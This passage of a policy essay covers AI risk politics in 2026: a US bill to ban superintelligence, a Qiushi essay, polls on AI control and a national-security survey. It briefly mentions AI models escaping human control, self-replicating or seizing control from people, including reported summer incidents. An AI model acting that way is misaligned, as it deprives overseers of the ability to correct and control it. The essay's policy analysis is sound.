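The framing returned to Washington in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to prohibit superintelligence, fifteen days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks or could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The first definition does not require a system to be dangerous or misaligned. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and would punish violations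 with up to 20 years in prison and what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

Sanders and Casar used the language of extinction more loosely in public. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), they warned that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people" and that the future of humanity was at stake. Swante Scholz, a supporter and Google DeepMind software engineer who spoke for himself, made a much stronger claim. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes him calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

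The warnings from Coxon and the researchers who backed him clearly helped the bill get attention, and employees of AI companies endorsed it. But Cappelletti also reports that Sanders had already been concentrating on AI for months, and in June had introduced a bill to tax the stock of the largest AI companies. Two governors who may run for president in 2028 acted in the same weeks. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a law that his state had already passed. The warnings may have changed the timing of these measures more than their content.

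The bill has not become law. It was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would take the lead.

### The warning in a Chinese party journal

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

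This warning takes up one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about other matters, including faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, American export controls and the gap between rich and poor countries. *Qiushi*'s *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a follow-up piece, recommends setting safety "red lines" and keeping AI under human control at all times. It also suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. Neither piece calls for slower development.

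The AI policy researcher Matt Sheehan considers the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. The post cautions that the passage may represent the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy. It adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean something looser, like an "intelligence burst".

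The essay appeared ten weeks after the American warnings. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that those warnings had drawn attention in China, and that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. An official Chinese framework from September 2024 includes the possibility of AI replicating itself and trying to seize control from people, and Qing Yuan's essay is built around a speech Xi Jinping gave in July 2026. The American warnings did not introduce the idea, though they may have encouraged the journal's editors to print a stronger sentence.

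Four days after the essay appeared, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short account of their meeting gives little detail. Sanders, Qing Yuan and Trump all treat powerful AI as a matter of national importance, but Sanders wants to stop it, Qing Yuan wants to develop it while keeping it under control, and Trump wants America to develop it first. Governments that shared a fear of losing control of AI would still have to decide which of these policies to follow.

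### What polls have asked the public

In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo, a majority of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday. The question set no time limit, and "destroy humanity" could mean extinction, a lasting dictatorship or the loss of what people value about human life. The wording also did not distinguish between an AI that acts by itself and one that people use as a weapon.

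In autumn 2026, pollsters asked about control of AI and the speed of its development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models "will act on their own to harm people". This worry is closer to misalignment, but "harm" can mean anything from a cyberattack to extinction. Most respondents wanted companies to slow AI development, not stop it.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Around eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This may not reflect widespread fear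 of a takeover, because almost as many gave the same importance to protecting workers, and few people would probably tell a pollster that human control is unimportant.

None of these results shows how much the September warnings changed opinion, because pollsters asked different questions before and after them. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment did rise, from 41% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. Worries about data centres and jobs could explain some of the demand for a slowdown.

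### A survey of national security professionals

Officials who would have to respond to a disaster are a different audience from the public. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and other specialists. The results appear in *AI and the Future of National Security*:

| Question | Result |
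|---|---|
| Chance of AI causing at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% of respondents said 5% or more |
| AI operates beyond human control with no way to regain it | 33% expected this within ten years |
| Greatest threats to US national security from AI | 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three |
| Own estimate of catastrophe compared with own acceptable level | 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk at or above that level |

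The threshold of 10 million deaths is far short of extinction and lower than the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic. The question also covers a virus or a war in which AI played a part, and the respondents' main concern was misuse.

The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), described the 61% as a majority of national security experts and left out that the figure covers only people who answered both questions. Of the respondents, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were not typical officials. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, supported the survey. However, the survey closed before the summer's incidents in which AI models escaped control, so the answers may now understate respondents' concern.

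The respondents came much closer to consensus on specific rules for nuclear weapons. Among them, 96% agreed that people, not AI, should make any decision to use the weapons, and 89% agreed that AI should not control nuclear command systems autonomously. They could support these rules without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

### The cost of each error

Claiming an expert consensus on extinction could provoke a backlash when the public hears from dissenters. An early example is *AIpocalypse Now*, in which the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) mocked how quickly the headlines about Coxon led to calls for a slower pace, and wrote that the chance of rational decisions falls to zero once everyone is talking about an issue. He still expects AI to enable terrorist attacks and perhaps a pandemic. He objects to the haste, and an exaggerated claim of agreement would give him a better reason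 to object. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but does not want it used as an excuse to entrench American AI companies or escalate the rivalry with China.

The opposite error is to treat disagreement as a reason to do nothing. In 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised his party to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the climate debate. The IPCC had already called human influence the likely main cause of recent warming, and Luntz acknowledged in the same memo that the scientific debate was closing. Emissions continued to rise for years afterwards, and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Experts on AI really are divided, so someone who wants to delay action could describe their disagreement accurately and leave out that many of the same experts want more work on safety.

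Supporters of precaution would rather act too early because a backlash can fade and a bad law can be repealed, but extinction cannot be reversed. However, an unnecessary ban could delay medical advances, and the powers needed to enforce it could outlast the fear that justified them. The choice is easier for measures that would be useful at any level of risk, such as independent tests of whether developers can contain their models, public reports of serious incidents, and human control of nuclear weapons. These measures meet both Narayanan and Kapoor's condition and that of the reader who answered them. A permanent ban is much harder to defend without some agreement on the size of the risk.
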